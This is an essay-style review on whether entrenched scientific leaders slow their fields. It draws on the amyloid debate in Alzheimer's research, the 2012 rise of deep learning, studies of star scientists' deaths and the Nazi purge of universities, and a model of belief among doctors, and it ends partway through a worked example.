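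Suppose any one method has a 20 percent chance of wrongly confirming a false claim. If three laboratories use unrelated methods, the chance that all three wrongly confirm it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If all three use the same method, and its errors come from a flaw that misleads everyone who uses it, the chance is still 20 percent. Both cases would look like three successful replications to an outsider.

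Duede and Evans give early artificial intelligence as an example. Early successes in chess and theorem proving by researchers who programmed computers with explicit rules and symbols drew interest and funding away from neural networks. The choice made sense at the time, because computers lacked the power and data that neural networks needed. But it also meant that researchers judged the symbolic approach largely on problems that suited it, which can keep an approach in the lead for too long even if it was the best one available when they chose it.

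How widely an idea has spread gives a rough check on whether it depends on a close circle of researchers. In *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, Donghyun Kang and colleagues measured how socially close the people citing each of 28,504 biomedical subfields were to the people working in it. Subfields cited mainly by close colleagues (one standard deviation below the average spread) had about 74 percent higher odds of a sudden collapse in citations than subfields cited more widely (one standard deviation above).

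One example is research led by Piero Anversa, who reported that stem cells could regenerate damaged hearts. The work attracted a lot of attention within a few years, mostly from nearby researchers, while Anversa sat on editorial boards and grant panels. Other laboratories could not reproduce the results, and journals eventually retracted more than 30 papers. Tasuku Honjo's early work on cancer immunotherapy attracted attention more slowly but spread to distant groups, and it led to treatments and a Nobel Prize.

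Most collapses do not involve misconduct, and a loss of citations does not prove an idea was wrong, since researchers may have solved the problem or moved on. Still, the results are evidence that dominance does not always last. Subfields in which star scientists wrote a larger share of the papers were more likely to collapse. Funding was slower to move, and more than 80 percent of the collapsed subfields went on to receive new grants.

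New methods may be one of the better ways to move a field away from an entrenched approach. Li and colleagues found that papers introducing methods were more likely than theoretical papers to displace earlier work. They used the disruption index, which favours tools, so part of this result may come from the measure. But Akerlof and Michaillat's model would also predict it. A biologist can test whether a new technique works even if everyone who might promote her prefers the old one.

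## Did a dominant group hold back Alzheimer's research?

β amyloid, the protein in Greenberg's citation study, is also at the centre of a long dispute about Alzheimer's disease. In 2019 Sharon Begley, a reporter for the medical news site STAT, published an investigation in which several scientists called the leading amyloid researchers a "cabal". By favouring their own theory, the critics said, these researchers had delayed a treatment by years.

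### The amyloid hypothesis

Brain cells make a protein called amyloid precursor protein, which enzymes cut into fragments. One fragment, β amyloid, clumps together between the cells and forms the plaques that Alois Alzheimer saw in 1906 in the brain of a patient who had died with dementia. According to the amyloid hypothesis, this build-up starts the disease. Tangles of another protein, tau, then form inside the cells, the cells die, and dementia follows. A drug that removed the amyloid early enough should therefore slow or stop the decline.

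*Cited References and Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) as Two Different Knowledge Representations* (2016) credits the amyloid hypothesis to a 1991 paper by Hardy and Allsop, and also cites one by Dennis Selkoe from the same year. The best evidence for the hypothesis was genetic. By the mid-1990s, researchers had found mutations in three genes that raise amyloid levels and cause dementia before age 65. People with Down syndrome have an extra copy of the gene for the amyloid precursor protein, and almost all of them have the brain changes of Alzheimer's by age 40, according to a meeting report by the coalition ACT-AD (2024). Mice with a mutated human gene developed plaques and memory loss, and improved when researchers cleared the amyloid. Large drug companies soon began targeting amyloid too.

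Researchers had reasons from the start to doubt that amyloid caused Alzheimer's. The inherited early form makes up only about 5 percent of cases. In 1991 a pathologist found plaques in the brains of old people who had died without dementia. The amount of plaque is also a poor guide to a patient's impairment. Sceptics suspected that amyloid was a by-product of the disease.

APM Reports (2019) dates the problem to the 1970s. In its account, the founder of the National Institute on Aging (NIA), the part of the NIH that leads Alzheimer's research, persuaded Americans that senility was a curable disease, and funding went to one theory. That seems too early for amyloid's dominance, because researchers did not identify β amyloid as the main component of plaques until 1984. The 1990s fit better, because the genetic findings and the mouse models date from then.

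### Rejected grants and papers

Begley interviewed more than two dozen scientists who had worked on other theories. The best-documented case is Ruth Itzhaki, a molecular neurobiologist at the University of Manchester, who in 1991 found herpes simplex virus in the brains of people who had died with Alzheimer's. Nearly half a dozen journals rejected her paper before a less prominent one accepted it.

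In 2004 Itzhaki applied unsuccessfully to the Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, for a fellowship meant to support unorthodox work. One of the four reviewers gave her top marks, but another scored her 3 out of 10 on key criteria and a third called infection "a fringe topic". In 2010 a reviewer of another proposal objected that few of her papers had appeared in leading journals, so her earlier rejections now counted against her.

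Other accounts are researchers' recollections. Rachael Neve, who had helped discover the gene for the precursor protein, said an NIH official told her to collaborate with amyloid researchers if she wanted more grants from his institute. Nikolaos Robakis of Mount Sinai said he had lost grants and that one of his junior researchers left for a safer subject after seeing his proposals fail. Malú Tansey, who studied inflammation, recalled that at her first talk as a junior academic, in 2002, a senior colleague stood up and said inflammation had nothing to do with Alzheimer's. She later concentrated on Parkinson's disease. Daniel Alkon and Raymond Tesi, scientists who were developing drugs with other targets, said companies were interested only in amyloid.

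These stories are consistent, but Begley chose people whose ideas fell outside the dominant theory. NIH panels turn down most applications, including many about amyloid, so a rejection alone is weak evidence of bias. George Perry, a longtime critic of the theory, has second-hand evidence, since a friend on a panel told him that he was denied a grant because of his views. Perry later became a dean, and Robakis has had NIH funding throughout.

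Zaven Khachaturian, who oversaw the NIH's early Alzheimer's funding, is harder to dismiss. He told Begley that supporters of the amyloid theory had spread through drug companies, journals and NIH review panels, and that people had stopped questioning the theory. A drug industry scientist described a subtler pressure. An executive whose amyloid drug failed could say that the best academics had recommended it, but an executive might lose their career if they had backed a different approach and it failed. That would keep companies working on amyloid even if no academic tried to block anyone.

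Begley herself concluded that the amyloid camp was "neither organized nor nefarious". Paul Aisen of the University of Southern California, a leading proponent, answered that he and his colleagues had a responsibility to choose the most promising studies, and he rejected the idea that more openness would have brought faster progress. Supporters also blamed tight budgets, since the NIH spent only $425 million on Alzheimer's in 2012. Selkoe agreed about the budgets and doubted that anyone had deliberately blocked other approaches, but he conceded that broader research would have left the field further ahead. His concession is some of the stronger testimony because it went against his own interests.

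### Amyloid's share of the money

Tesi estimated that in 2015, 90 percent of spending on Alzheimer's research and drug development was based on the assumption that reducing amyloid was the way to succeed. Counts of drugs in clinical trials give a much lower figure. The Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline is Growing in Size, Number and Variety* (2026) summarises an annual review led by Jeffrey Cummings of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas.

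| Target | Share of drugs in trials a decade ago | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amyloid | 33% | About 20% |
| Tau | 6% | About 20% |
| Inflammation and the immune system | 6% | About 20% |

A few very large amyloid trials could have used far more than a third of the money, but 90 percent still looks like an exaggeration. UNLV, Cummings's university, puts amyloid's current share at 18 percent, the same as in 2024.

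The total number of drugs grew by 35 percent over the decade, to 158, which implies about 117 at the start. On these figures, amyloid drugs fell from roughly 39 to 30 while tau drugs rose from about 7 to 32, so companies were cutting back on amyloid as well as adding new approaches. Over the longer history of the field, though, *The Clinical Trials Landscape for Alzheimer's Disease* sorted trials by how the drugs work and found that anti-amyloid drugs were the largest class.

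Estimates of amyloid's share of NIH funding differ widely. In *Blots on a field?* (2022), an investigation for *Science*, the journalist Charles Piller reported that projects mentioning amyloids received about $1.6 billion that year, roughly half of the NIH's Alzheimer's funding. In *Contrary to Clear, Verifiable Facts, Secretary Kennedy Continues to Repeat Harmful Myths*, the Alzheimer's Association says that under 14 percent of new NIH Alzheimer's projects from 2014 to 2023 focused on amyloid as a treatment target.

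Both figures could be right. The *Science* figure is probably too high as a measure of support for the hypothesis, because projects that mention amyloid may be testing a rival theory. Itzhaki's work, for example, examined whether herpes infection leads to plaques. The Association's figure is probably too low, because it leaves out basic research on amyloid that isn't aimed directly at a treatment. The Association also had a reason to prefer a narrow definition, since it was defending the field against the US health secretary's claim that other hypotheses had been "shut down".

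Neither figure covers the 1990s and 2000s, when many of the events in Begley's article took place. The records show that amyloid was the largest single target, but not how dominant it was at its peak.

### The retracted paper

In 2006 Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues at the University of Minnesota reported in *Nature* finding a small cluster of amyloid molecules, called Aβ\*56, in the brains of mice. When they injected it into young rats, the rats' memory got worse. The *Science* investigation found that images in this paper and many of Lesné's others appeared to have been altered. Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, had followed up online complaints about a few of Lesné's other papers and found many more suspect images, including those in the *Nature* paper, though he did not claim to have proved misconduct.

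Pesquisa FAPESP's *Detours in the labyrinth of Alzheimer's disease* reports that Ashe later acknowledged that the paper contained manipulated images and asked *Nature* to retract it. The journal's *Retraction Note* (2024) describes signs of splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool, and says that the data cannot be verified from the surviving records. Ashe and five co-authors agreed with the retraction, while Lesné disagreed.

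By 2022 the paper had been cited about 2,300 times. Only four other basic research reports on Alzheimer's published since 2006 had more citations. Annual NIH funding for research on amyloid clusters of this general kind, called oligomers, had risen from almost nothing to $287 million in 2021. Thomas Südhof, a Nobel laureate at Stanford, told *Science* that the paper had given the amyloid hypothesis an important boost when doubts about it were growing.

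Yet the amyloid hypothesis was fifteen years old in 2006, and $287 million was only about 9 percent of the NIH's spending on Alzheimer's and related dementias. Mathias Jucker of the University of Tübingen said in Alzforum's *Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ\*56, Accused of Image Manipulation* that the field would have developed the same way without Lesné's work. Ashe added that drug developers had been targeting the amyloid in plaques, a different form from the one in her paper. Both have an interest in limiting the damage, but the dates support them. The retraction removes one line of evidence about oligomers and does little to explain why earlier drugs failed.

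Many researchers told Alzforum that they had looked for Aβ\*56 without success. More worryingly, most never published this. According to *Science*, journals often have little interest in negative results, and researchers may hesitate to contradict a famous colleague. But one of the few who did publish was Selkoe, a leading defender of the amyloid hypothesis, who reported in 2008 that he could not find the cluster in human tissue or fluid. The Alzheimer's Association says the field quickly moved on, but people continued to cite the paper often.

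### What the drugs achieved

Private companies spent an estimated $42.5 billion on Alzheimer's trials of all kinds over 25 years, according to *Machine Learning to Promote Translational Research* (2024), and for most of that time the amyloid drugs failed. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two trials of its antibody aducanumab because they seemed certain to miss their goals. *Aducanumab* (Karlawish, 2019) recounts that bad news followed about BACE inhibitors, which block one of the enzymes that cut β amyloid out of its precursor.

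In some trials, patients who took enzyme-blocking drugs did worse than those on a placebo. Many researchers blamed side effects. Charles Glabe of the University of California, Irvine, who supplied an antibody for the 2006 paper, told Alzforum that this explanation was the field's biggest mistake. The drugs had cut amyloid production as intended, so he thought the harm showed that researchers had misunderstood what amyloid does. Glabe still thinks amyloid causes the disease, but from inside cells.

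Two antibodies that clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, eventually worked well enough for American regulators to approve them. The table gives results from their main trials, published in 2023 by Christopher van Dyck and colleagues (lecanemab) and John Sims and colleagues (donanemab). Scores are on an 18-point scale of memory and everyday functioning, where higher means worse dementia.

| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
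|---|---|---|
| Length of trial | 18 months | 76 weeks |
| Average worsening on placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
| Average worsening on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Difference | 0.45 points | 0.70 points |
| Relative slowing | 27% | 29% |

If decline is steady, patients on either drug ended their trial about where the placebo group had been five months earlier. Scans showed brain swelling in about 13 percent of patients on lecanemab and 24 percent on donanemab, compared with about 2 percent on placebo. Most patients with swelling had no symptoms, but it can occasionally be fatal.

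In April 2026 a review by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, combined 17 trials of seven anti-amyloid antibodies and found little meaningful benefit. HealthDay reports that the average effect on dementia severity was 0.12 of a standard deviation. Many Alzheimer's researchers objected because 15 of the trials had tested drugs that failed or that companies had withdrawn (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). That is a good objection for a patient deciding whether to take lecanemab, but an assessment of the field's long investment in amyloid should count the failed drugs too.

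The alternatives Begley described have not done better so far. Alkon's drug bryostatin, meant to restore connections between brain cells, missed the main goal of a larger trial later in 2019. In 2025 a Columbia University team reported that an antiviral drug had not slowed decline, and Tesi's company announced that its anti-inflammatory drug had also missed its trial's main goal. The company pointed to better results in a subgroup, but these need confirming in another trial.

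Results from late 2026 are more encouraging for tau. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports that diranersen, which reduces the amount of tau that cells make, slowed decline by 38 percent over 96 weeks in a mid-stage trial. The difference was 1.09 points on the same 18-point scale, larger than for either antibody. But this was an interim result for the best-performing dose, and such results tend to overstate a drug's effect. The comparison was also with patients who had initially been assigned a placebo. A month earlier, sabirnetug, an antibody designed to attack amyloid oligomers, had lowered amyloid but missed its trial's main goal, and its developer decided to abandon it (Walters, 2026, *Sabirnetug Misses Primary Endpoint in Phase 2 Alzheimer Disease Trial*).

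### Was amyloid a reasonable bet?

The amyloid hypothesis appears to be incomplete rather than wrong. The genetic evidence for it is strong, and two drugs that remove amyloid slow the disease slightly. But some evidence, including the excuses for failed drugs and the unpublished replications, fits the harshest reading, that influential people protected a wrong idea.

Defenders can reasonably say that focusing on amyloid was a sensible choice given how hard the problem was. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, a 2026 opinion paper, cites an analysis in which only one of 244 compounds tested between 2002 and 2012 won approval, and it argues that drugs with other targets failed as well. This makes it unlikely that researchers missed an easy cure by focusing on amyloid. Still, a choice that was sensible in 1995 needed better justification after a decade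 of failed trials, and the difficulty of treating Alzheimer's was a reason to try more approaches.

The evidence best supports a middle view that a partly right idea crowded out others. This evidence includes Selkoe's concession and the small share of drugs that targeted tau a decade ago. The case will be stronger if larger trials confirm the diranersen result. But nobody can say how much time the field lost. Alkon's estimate of 10 to 15 years is a guess, and companies could not simply have developed diranersen in the 1990s, because regulators did not approve a drug of its type for any disease of the nervous system until 2016.

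The field also diversified while its leaders were still active. In 2022, when the shift away from amyloid was well under way, Selkoe was still co-directing a research centre in Boston and Ashe was still running her laboratory. By 2018, Congress had tripled the NIH's annual budget for Alzheimer's and related dementias in three years, to $1.9 billion (*Science*, 2018). One newcomer to the field was Darren Baker, a molecular biologist at the Mayo Clinic who had studied cancer and ageing. He saw little chance of a cancer grant, so he gave mice with an Alzheimer's-like illness a drug that kills aged cells, and the results won him NIA funding for his own laboratory.

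By 2023 the NIA had supported 18 new drugs that reached human trials, only three of which targeted amyloid, according to ACT-AD. It had also opened a funding scheme for early trials of treatments that targeted neither amyloid nor tau. Even if half of the NIH's Alzheimer's money in 2022 went to projects that mentioned amyloid, the other half was nearly four times its entire Alzheimer's budget in 2012. The new money arrived during the same years as some of the worst trial failures, so it is hard to tell whether the money or the failures did more to broaden the field.

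## Can a field change direction while its leaders stay?

Machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples, switched its main method within a few years of 2012, before its leading figures had retired or died. This is probably the best recent counterexample to Planck's principle. Researchers have since traced what happened to thousands of people who were already in the field.

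### From unfashionable to dominant

The winning method, the neural network, was decades old. It is a web of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) write in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* that researchers used neural networks heavily for image recognition in the 1990s, but that the networks "fell out of fashion" with the rise of support vector machines, a rival technique. According to Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, neural networks lost favor because they were slow to train and nobody could guarantee that training would find the best solution.

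Neural network research also faced prejudice. Yoshua Bengio, who kept working on neural networks, recalls in Deep Dojo's *firsthand history of deep learning* that he had to pressure his students to join him because they feared reviewers would reject their papers. Reviewers did reject such papers quite often. Andrey Kurenkov, who has written a history of the subject, suspects that accounts of this period are somewhat exaggerated.

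In autumn 2012 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network now called AlexNet in a yearly contest to identify objects in photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million labelled pictures. AlexNet's error rate was over ten percentage points lower than any competitor's, and the team presented the work that December at NeurIPS, one of the two leading machine-learning conferences. Koch and Peterson point out that the design was nearly identical to one Yann LeCun had published in 1989, but AlexNet was far bigger, with 60 million adjustable values instead of 10,000, and it ran on graphics cards.

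At the contest's workshop, researchers argued over whether the success would carry over to object detection, where a program must also find where each object is. Girshick and colleagues settled the question on PASCAL VOC, a detection benchmark on which progress had been slow since 2010. Their network scored 53.7 percent, while a system that used older techniques on the same candidate regions scored 35.1 percent. The network also beat an earlier method that Girshick had helped develop.

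In 2013 LeCun, Bengio and others founded the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a separate conference for deep learning (work on many-layered networks). It soon ranked alongside the two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML.

### What happened to the people already there

Bao and Li, in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025, revised October 2026), tracked the NeurIPS and ICML papers of 5,359 researchers who had published at either conference between 2003 and 2012. Their data run up to 2022, covering ten years on either side of the shift.

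They measured persistence by how closely a researcher's papers in a given year resembled their earlier ones. Software turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity from 0 to 100. Someone who applied deep learning to an old problem would therefore count as having moved. To make the comparison fair, the software drew equal numbers of old and new papers and repeated the draw 1,000 times. The average score was 41.

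The measure of impact was a paper's citation rank, also from 0 to 100, among papers at the same conference in the same year. In simplified form, the model was:

Impact = β₁ Persistence + β₂ (Persistence × After) + controls + α + γ

"After" is 1 from 2013 onwards and 0 before. The model has a constant for each researcher (α) and each calendar year (γ), as in the model of star scientists' deaths. The controls cover the researcher's previous results and co-authors.

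β₁ was almost exactly zero, so before 2013 it made no difference to citations whether people stuck to their subject. β₂ was −0.177. After the shift, a researcher whose work was ten points more persistent ranked about 1.8 places lower out of 100, but published about 0.28 more papers a year. The table compares different levels of persistence after the shift with a score of 30 to 40.

| Persistence score | Difference in citation rank | Difference in papers per year |
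|---|---|---|
| 20–30 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| 50–60 | −3.0 | +0.5 |
| 70–80 | −6.9 | +1.8 |
| 80–90 | −8.5 | +3.4 |

Bao and Li call the loss of citations a "rigidity penalty", but persistence was not obviously a mistake. When they multiplied each researcher's number of papers by their citation rank, the most persistent researchers scored highest. A university that counts publications would have rewarded them for persisting.

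The study's abstract describes the slow adapters as previously successful people and members of old teams. In the detailed results, that description fits researchers who published a lot much better than those who were highly cited. Each extra paper in the previous year was associated with 3.2 more points of persistence, but moving from the 50th to the 90th percentile for citations with only 0.6. People writing with long-standing co-authors also stayed closer to their earlier work. But this part of the analysis pools all twenty years, so it shows who generally sticks to a subject but not whether they resisted deep learning in particular.

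### How solid is the penalty?

The penalty is small, and the full model explains only about 3 percent of the variation in impact. Bao and Li's yearly estimates show almost no effect from 2013 to 2015 and a gradual decline afterwards, and only the 2022 estimate is clearly distinguishable from chance. A slow decline makes sense if the rest of the field took years to convert, but later causes could also have contributed, such as the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017.

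A stricter comparison weakens the result further. The researchers paired 926 persistent scientists with 926 less persistent ones who had looked similar before 2013. The persistent group published 0.84 more papers a year, but their citation rank was only about one point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because each person is counted in one group for the whole decade, the comparison could miss a modest effect.

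The penalty is also hard to estimate because some people stopped publishing at the two conferences. Assuming that they continued at their earlier level makes the penalty slightly larger, and assuming that they all had no impact makes it disappear. The second assumption understates their impact, because other researchers kept citing their older papers.

The gain in papers may be partly an artefact of how persistence was measured. The measure compares a researcher's papers from one year with an equal number of their older papers, and larger sets can look more alike because individual differences average out. On an alternative measure that didn't match numbers, a typical difference in persistence was associated with only 0.08 more papers a year, while the citation penalty hardly changed.

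Citations also follow fashion, so a specialist in an older method may lose readers even if the work is as good as ever. When Bao and Li compared papers only with others on the same topic in the same year, the penalty shrank by about a fifth. But they sorted the whole field into just thirty topics, so a fashion for one method within a topic could explain some of the remaining penalty. They accept that their data cannot separate reviewers' preferences from real differences in quality.

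### A revolution from inside

Bao and Li present their findings as a complement to those on the deaths of star scientists. In their view, a breakthrough can devalue what incumbents know and so create an opening much like the one left by a death, even though the incumbents remain.

Their evidence supports only part of this. Everyone in the sample was already publishing at the top conferences, so the study shows influence moving among insiders and provides little evidence about outsiders. The share of first-time authors at NeurIPS and ICML did not jump after 2013. Even at ICLR, the new conference, 65 members of this established group wrote or co-wrote 77 percent of the papers accepted in the first year.

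Some researchers did leave, however. The number of people in the sample who published at NeurIPS or ICML fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 791 in 2013. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the sample includes people whose only paper appeared in 2012 but excludes those whose first paper appeared in 2013. Those who left tended to be less productive and slightly earlier in their careers, which is the opposite of what Planck's principle would lead one to expect.

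Senior researchers were among the first supporters of deep learning, as they were with plate tectonics, although two of AlexNet's three creators were students. The third, Hinton, was 64 when AlexNet won. LeCun had worked with him in Toronto in the late 1980s, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts, and both had kept working on neural networks while the approach was out of favor.

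These men were also extremely persistent. The penalty applied on average to people who persisted with methods that lost, and in 2005 few could have known which methods those would be. Researchers whose earlier work was close to deep learning published more after 2013 than those slightly further away, and had less need to change. If everyone had made the sensible move to support vector machines in 2000, there might have been nobody to build AlexNet. Kuhn defended stubborn scientists with much the same argument.

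### Why it could happen so quickly

The most important condition was a test that both sides accepted. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four parts of such a benchmark: a prediction task, a shared dataset with some data held back for evaluation, a score and a public ranking. An unknown student can top the ranking without persuading a committee that the idea is promising. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher, says in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that there was "a lot of stigma around deep learning", and that it took striking results on a familiar benchmark to begin changing minds.

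The field had already learned to accept such results. Koch and Peterson trace the practice to DARPA, the American military's research agency, which held a speech-recognition contest in 1987. To everyone's surprise, a statistical program, the kind linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", narrowly beat one built on linguistic rules. The next year it won decisively against more competitors.

A benchmark has this effect only when one method clearly wins. *Position* (2026), an essay on machine-learning research, cites evidence that rankings often depend on which test set the organisers choose, and that chance variation can exceed the reported gains. So a one-point win in 2012 would have proved little, but AlexNet's margin was much too large to attribute to chance. The gain on PASCAL VOC showed that its advantage did not depend on a single set of images.

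Checking the result was also cheap. The pictures were public, and the graphics cards were made for video-game players. Girshick and colleagues rebuilt the network with free software and came within 2.2 percentage points of its accuracy. A challenger to deep learning would find this harder. François Chollet, a Google engineer, told Koch and Peterson that the cost of a large training run had risen from $1 million to $100 million, so anyone whose rival idea works only at that scale has to convince a rich backer without a result to show.

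ICLR, the new conference, probably mattered less. It gave deep learning a venue where reviewers wouldn't reject a paper for being about neural networks, but it published only 6.8 percent of the sample's papers between 2013 and 2017. Most of the change took place at NeurIPS and ICML, whose topics moved steadily closer to ICLR's.

Most of the industry money came after the breakthrough, so it explains the speed of the change better than its origin. All three of AlexNet's creators were working for Google within six months, according to HITB's *Google's AI Wizard Unveils a New Twist on Neural Networks*. By 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta were spending at least $20 billion a year on AI research, compared with just over $6 billion from the US government. Young researchers could therefore build a career on neural networks even if every professor on a hiring committee disliked the approach. That removed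 one of the main ways an existing approach stays dominant.

The new approach then became entrenched too. Koch and Peterson found that publications on deep learning rose sharply from 2013 while research on other methods stood still, so the other methods' share of a fast-growing field shrank. They partly blame the benchmarks. When a paper needs a record score, the safest plan is to slightly improve the current best method, and approaches that are easier to understand or need less data struggle to compete. Former outsiders can also become an establishment. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of neural networks, who had a stake in who got the credit, complained in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio "heavily cite each other" and leave out earlier work.

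### Fields with no decisive test

We cannot tell from one case how often fields change in this way, and Bao and Li call this one atypical because industry sped up the change and computer scientists publish unusually fast. A field may also change direction without a leaderboard. Geologists changed their minds after discoveries about the sea floor, and physicists took up string theory after a calculation that others could check. In these cases, as with AlexNet, opponents accepted the evidence as relevant.

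Many fields, arguably including AI alignment, have limited agreement on how to compare results. Koch and Peterson write that AI research had none from the 1950s to the 1980s, when rival camps used generous grants to pursue their own theories of intelligence. No camp won the argument. The programs fell short of their promises, funders lost patience, and DARPA eventually imposed a test from outside.

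Even a clear victory matters less to researchers who want something else from a method. *From inference to prediction* (2026) found that deep learning has spread across the sciences since 2015, but medicine still relies heavily on logistic regression, an older statistical technique. A doctor who wants to know how much smoking raises the risk of a disease needs an estimate for smoking, and a network that only predicts who will fall ill does not readily give one. A benchmark would not resolve such a disagreement, because the two sides would first have to agree on what to score.

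In a field without an agreed test, the judgement of senior people counts for more. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, a worse approach can survive indefinitely under these low-power conditions. A leader's departure might matter more in such a field than it would have in machine learning, but only if the people who choose the successor do not share the leader's views.

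## Would faster turnover be better for science?

Faster turnover would not necessarily be better for science. A leader's departure can open a field to outsiders, but it also takes away ideas, skills and teaching that other people relied on. Economists have measured these losses by studying scientists and inventors who left for reasons unrelated to the state of their research.

### What co-authors lose

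Two of the three researchers who studied stars' subfields had published a study of stars' collaborators nine years earlier. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) compared the co-authors of 112 eminent American life scientists who had died suddenly at 67 or younger with similar co-authors of stars who lived.

After a star scientist died, their co-authors' output fell by 5 to 8 percent, counting papers in leading journals more heavily, and never recovered. The fall became clear only after three or four years, perhaps because the star's last ideas took time to run out and NIH grants typically last three to five years. Each star had about 47 co-authors in the data, so the combined loss equals the output of roughly two to four average co-authors, in addition to the star's own.

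Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas. Those whose research topics were closest to the star's lost about 12 percent, though the differences between close and distant topics could have been due to chance. Co-authors of heavily cited stars also lost more than average. If the stars had mainly been steering money towards their friends, co-authors should have suffered most when the star had ties to NIH review panels or controlled very large grants. The data showed neither pattern, and former students did not lose more than others. Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out that stars had also helped their co-authors with journal editors.

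Collaborators' papers within the star's subfields fell by about a fifth in the later study, while collaborators' total output fell much less in the earlier one. This suggests that many collaborators moved to other problems and kept publishing, although the two studies used different samples and measures.

The loss was larger for younger co-authors, and the researchers could not detect one among those more than 25 years into their careers. A policy of pushing stars out early could therefore hurt some of the younger scientists it is meant to help.

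Losing an ordinary collaborator can also set inventors back. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-specific capital and innovation*, used American tax and patent records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents, then compared the two inventors' past partners. Eight years after the death, the dead inventors' partners were earning 4 percent less than the living inventors' partners, and their patent output, weighted by citations, was 15 percent lower.

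Jaravel and colleagues found no similar effect on people who had shared only an employer with the dead inventor, or on partners of the inventor's partners. The inventor and the surviving partner would have produced most of the lost patents together. The value of a partnership also seemed to grow as two people learned to work together, so even an equally talented replacement would take years to make up for the loss.

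### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which employed most German professors. By the end of 1934 the universities had dismissed about 14 percent of their physicists, 13 percent of their chemists and 18 percent of their mathematicians. Albert Einstein and John von Neumann were among them. Losses varied widely between departments. Heidelberg eventually lost 60 percent of its mathematicians but none of its physicists.

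The economist Fabian Waldinger used these differences to estimate what the people left behind had lost. His 2010 paper, *Quality Matters*, traced everyone who earned a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors, and compared students in departments that had lost professors with students elsewhere. The table gives the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in quality, which is roughly the gap between a good department and an average one.

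| Outcome for a doctoral student | Effect of the better department |
|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a leading journal | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | +10 percentage points |
| Received at least one citation in their lifetime | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations (average about 11) | +6.3 |

These effects were large and lasted for the students' whole careers. But Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, found that physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts were just as productive after their departments lost colleagues, even very distinguished ones.

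The dismissals still harmed some established scientists. In a 2009 version of the same study, Waldinger reported that losing a co-author of average quality cut a scientist's output by about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry. The effect appeared only when the two had published together in the previous four years. Many of these co-authors worked at other universities. Collaborating with a great scientist seems to have mattered much more than working in the same building, and the American study of star scientists who died found the same.

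The dismissals also reduced the output of whole departments. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared them with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 percent of a department's scientific talent reduced its output four times as much as losing 10 percent of its facilities. According to a 2012 draft, bombed departments had recovered by 1961, while the effect of the dismissals was still visible in 1980. Waldinger traced much of this to recruitment, which studies of individual colleagues would miss. Departments that had lost their best scientists went on to hire weaker ones, even though the remaining staff were as productive as before.

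The Nazi purge of German universities is a poor guide to what a retirement scheme would do, because it removed people of all ages, many of them among the best in their fields, and most of the posts stayed empty for years. Many of the victims found university posts abroad, so the loss to Germany was greater than the loss to science. Evidence from sudden deaths also overstates the harm of an orderly departure, because someone who retires can finish joint projects and keep giving advice.

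All of these studies measure how much people produced, and none tests whether the work took a new direction. A field could publish less and still benefit if it stopped pursuing a bad idea. Azoulay and colleagues, quoting Planck, suggested that another circle of researchers might slowly grow as the star's circle shrank. The study of subfields later found such growth among outsiders, but no clear rise in total output. On this evidence, turnover does well-documented harm, and it is uncertain whether science benefits overall.

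### How stubbornness can help

Senior scientists who refuse to abandon an old idea may be useful even if they have no new ones. The best-known argument for this comes from a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes the model using doctors who must choose between two drugs.

Everyone knows that drug A works half the time. Drug B is new, and works either slightly more often (with probability 0.5 + ε) or slightly less often (0.5 − ε). In fact B is better, but the doctors don't know this. Each of them starts with a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that B is better, and the model then repeats three steps:

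1. Doctors whose belief is above 0.5 prescribe B to a batch of patients, and the others prescribe A.
2. Each doctor sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
3. Each doctor updates their belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

Doctors learn nothing new from prescribing A because its success rate is already known. If every doctor's belief that B is better falls below 0.5, they all prescribe A and never get the evidence about B that could correct their mistake.

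The updating rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the belief divided by one minus the belief:

New odds = old odds × [(0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε)]^(successes − failures)

In the invented example below, ε is 0.1, so B works for 60 percent of patients. The odds therefore rise by half for every success beyond the number of failures. Ellen and Grace start by favouring B, while Farid and Hugo favour A. Ellen and Grace each give B to ten patients. Ellen is unlucky and sees only three successes, while Grace sees the expected six.

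| Belief that B is better | At the start | If all four share results | If Ellen and Grace are not in contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
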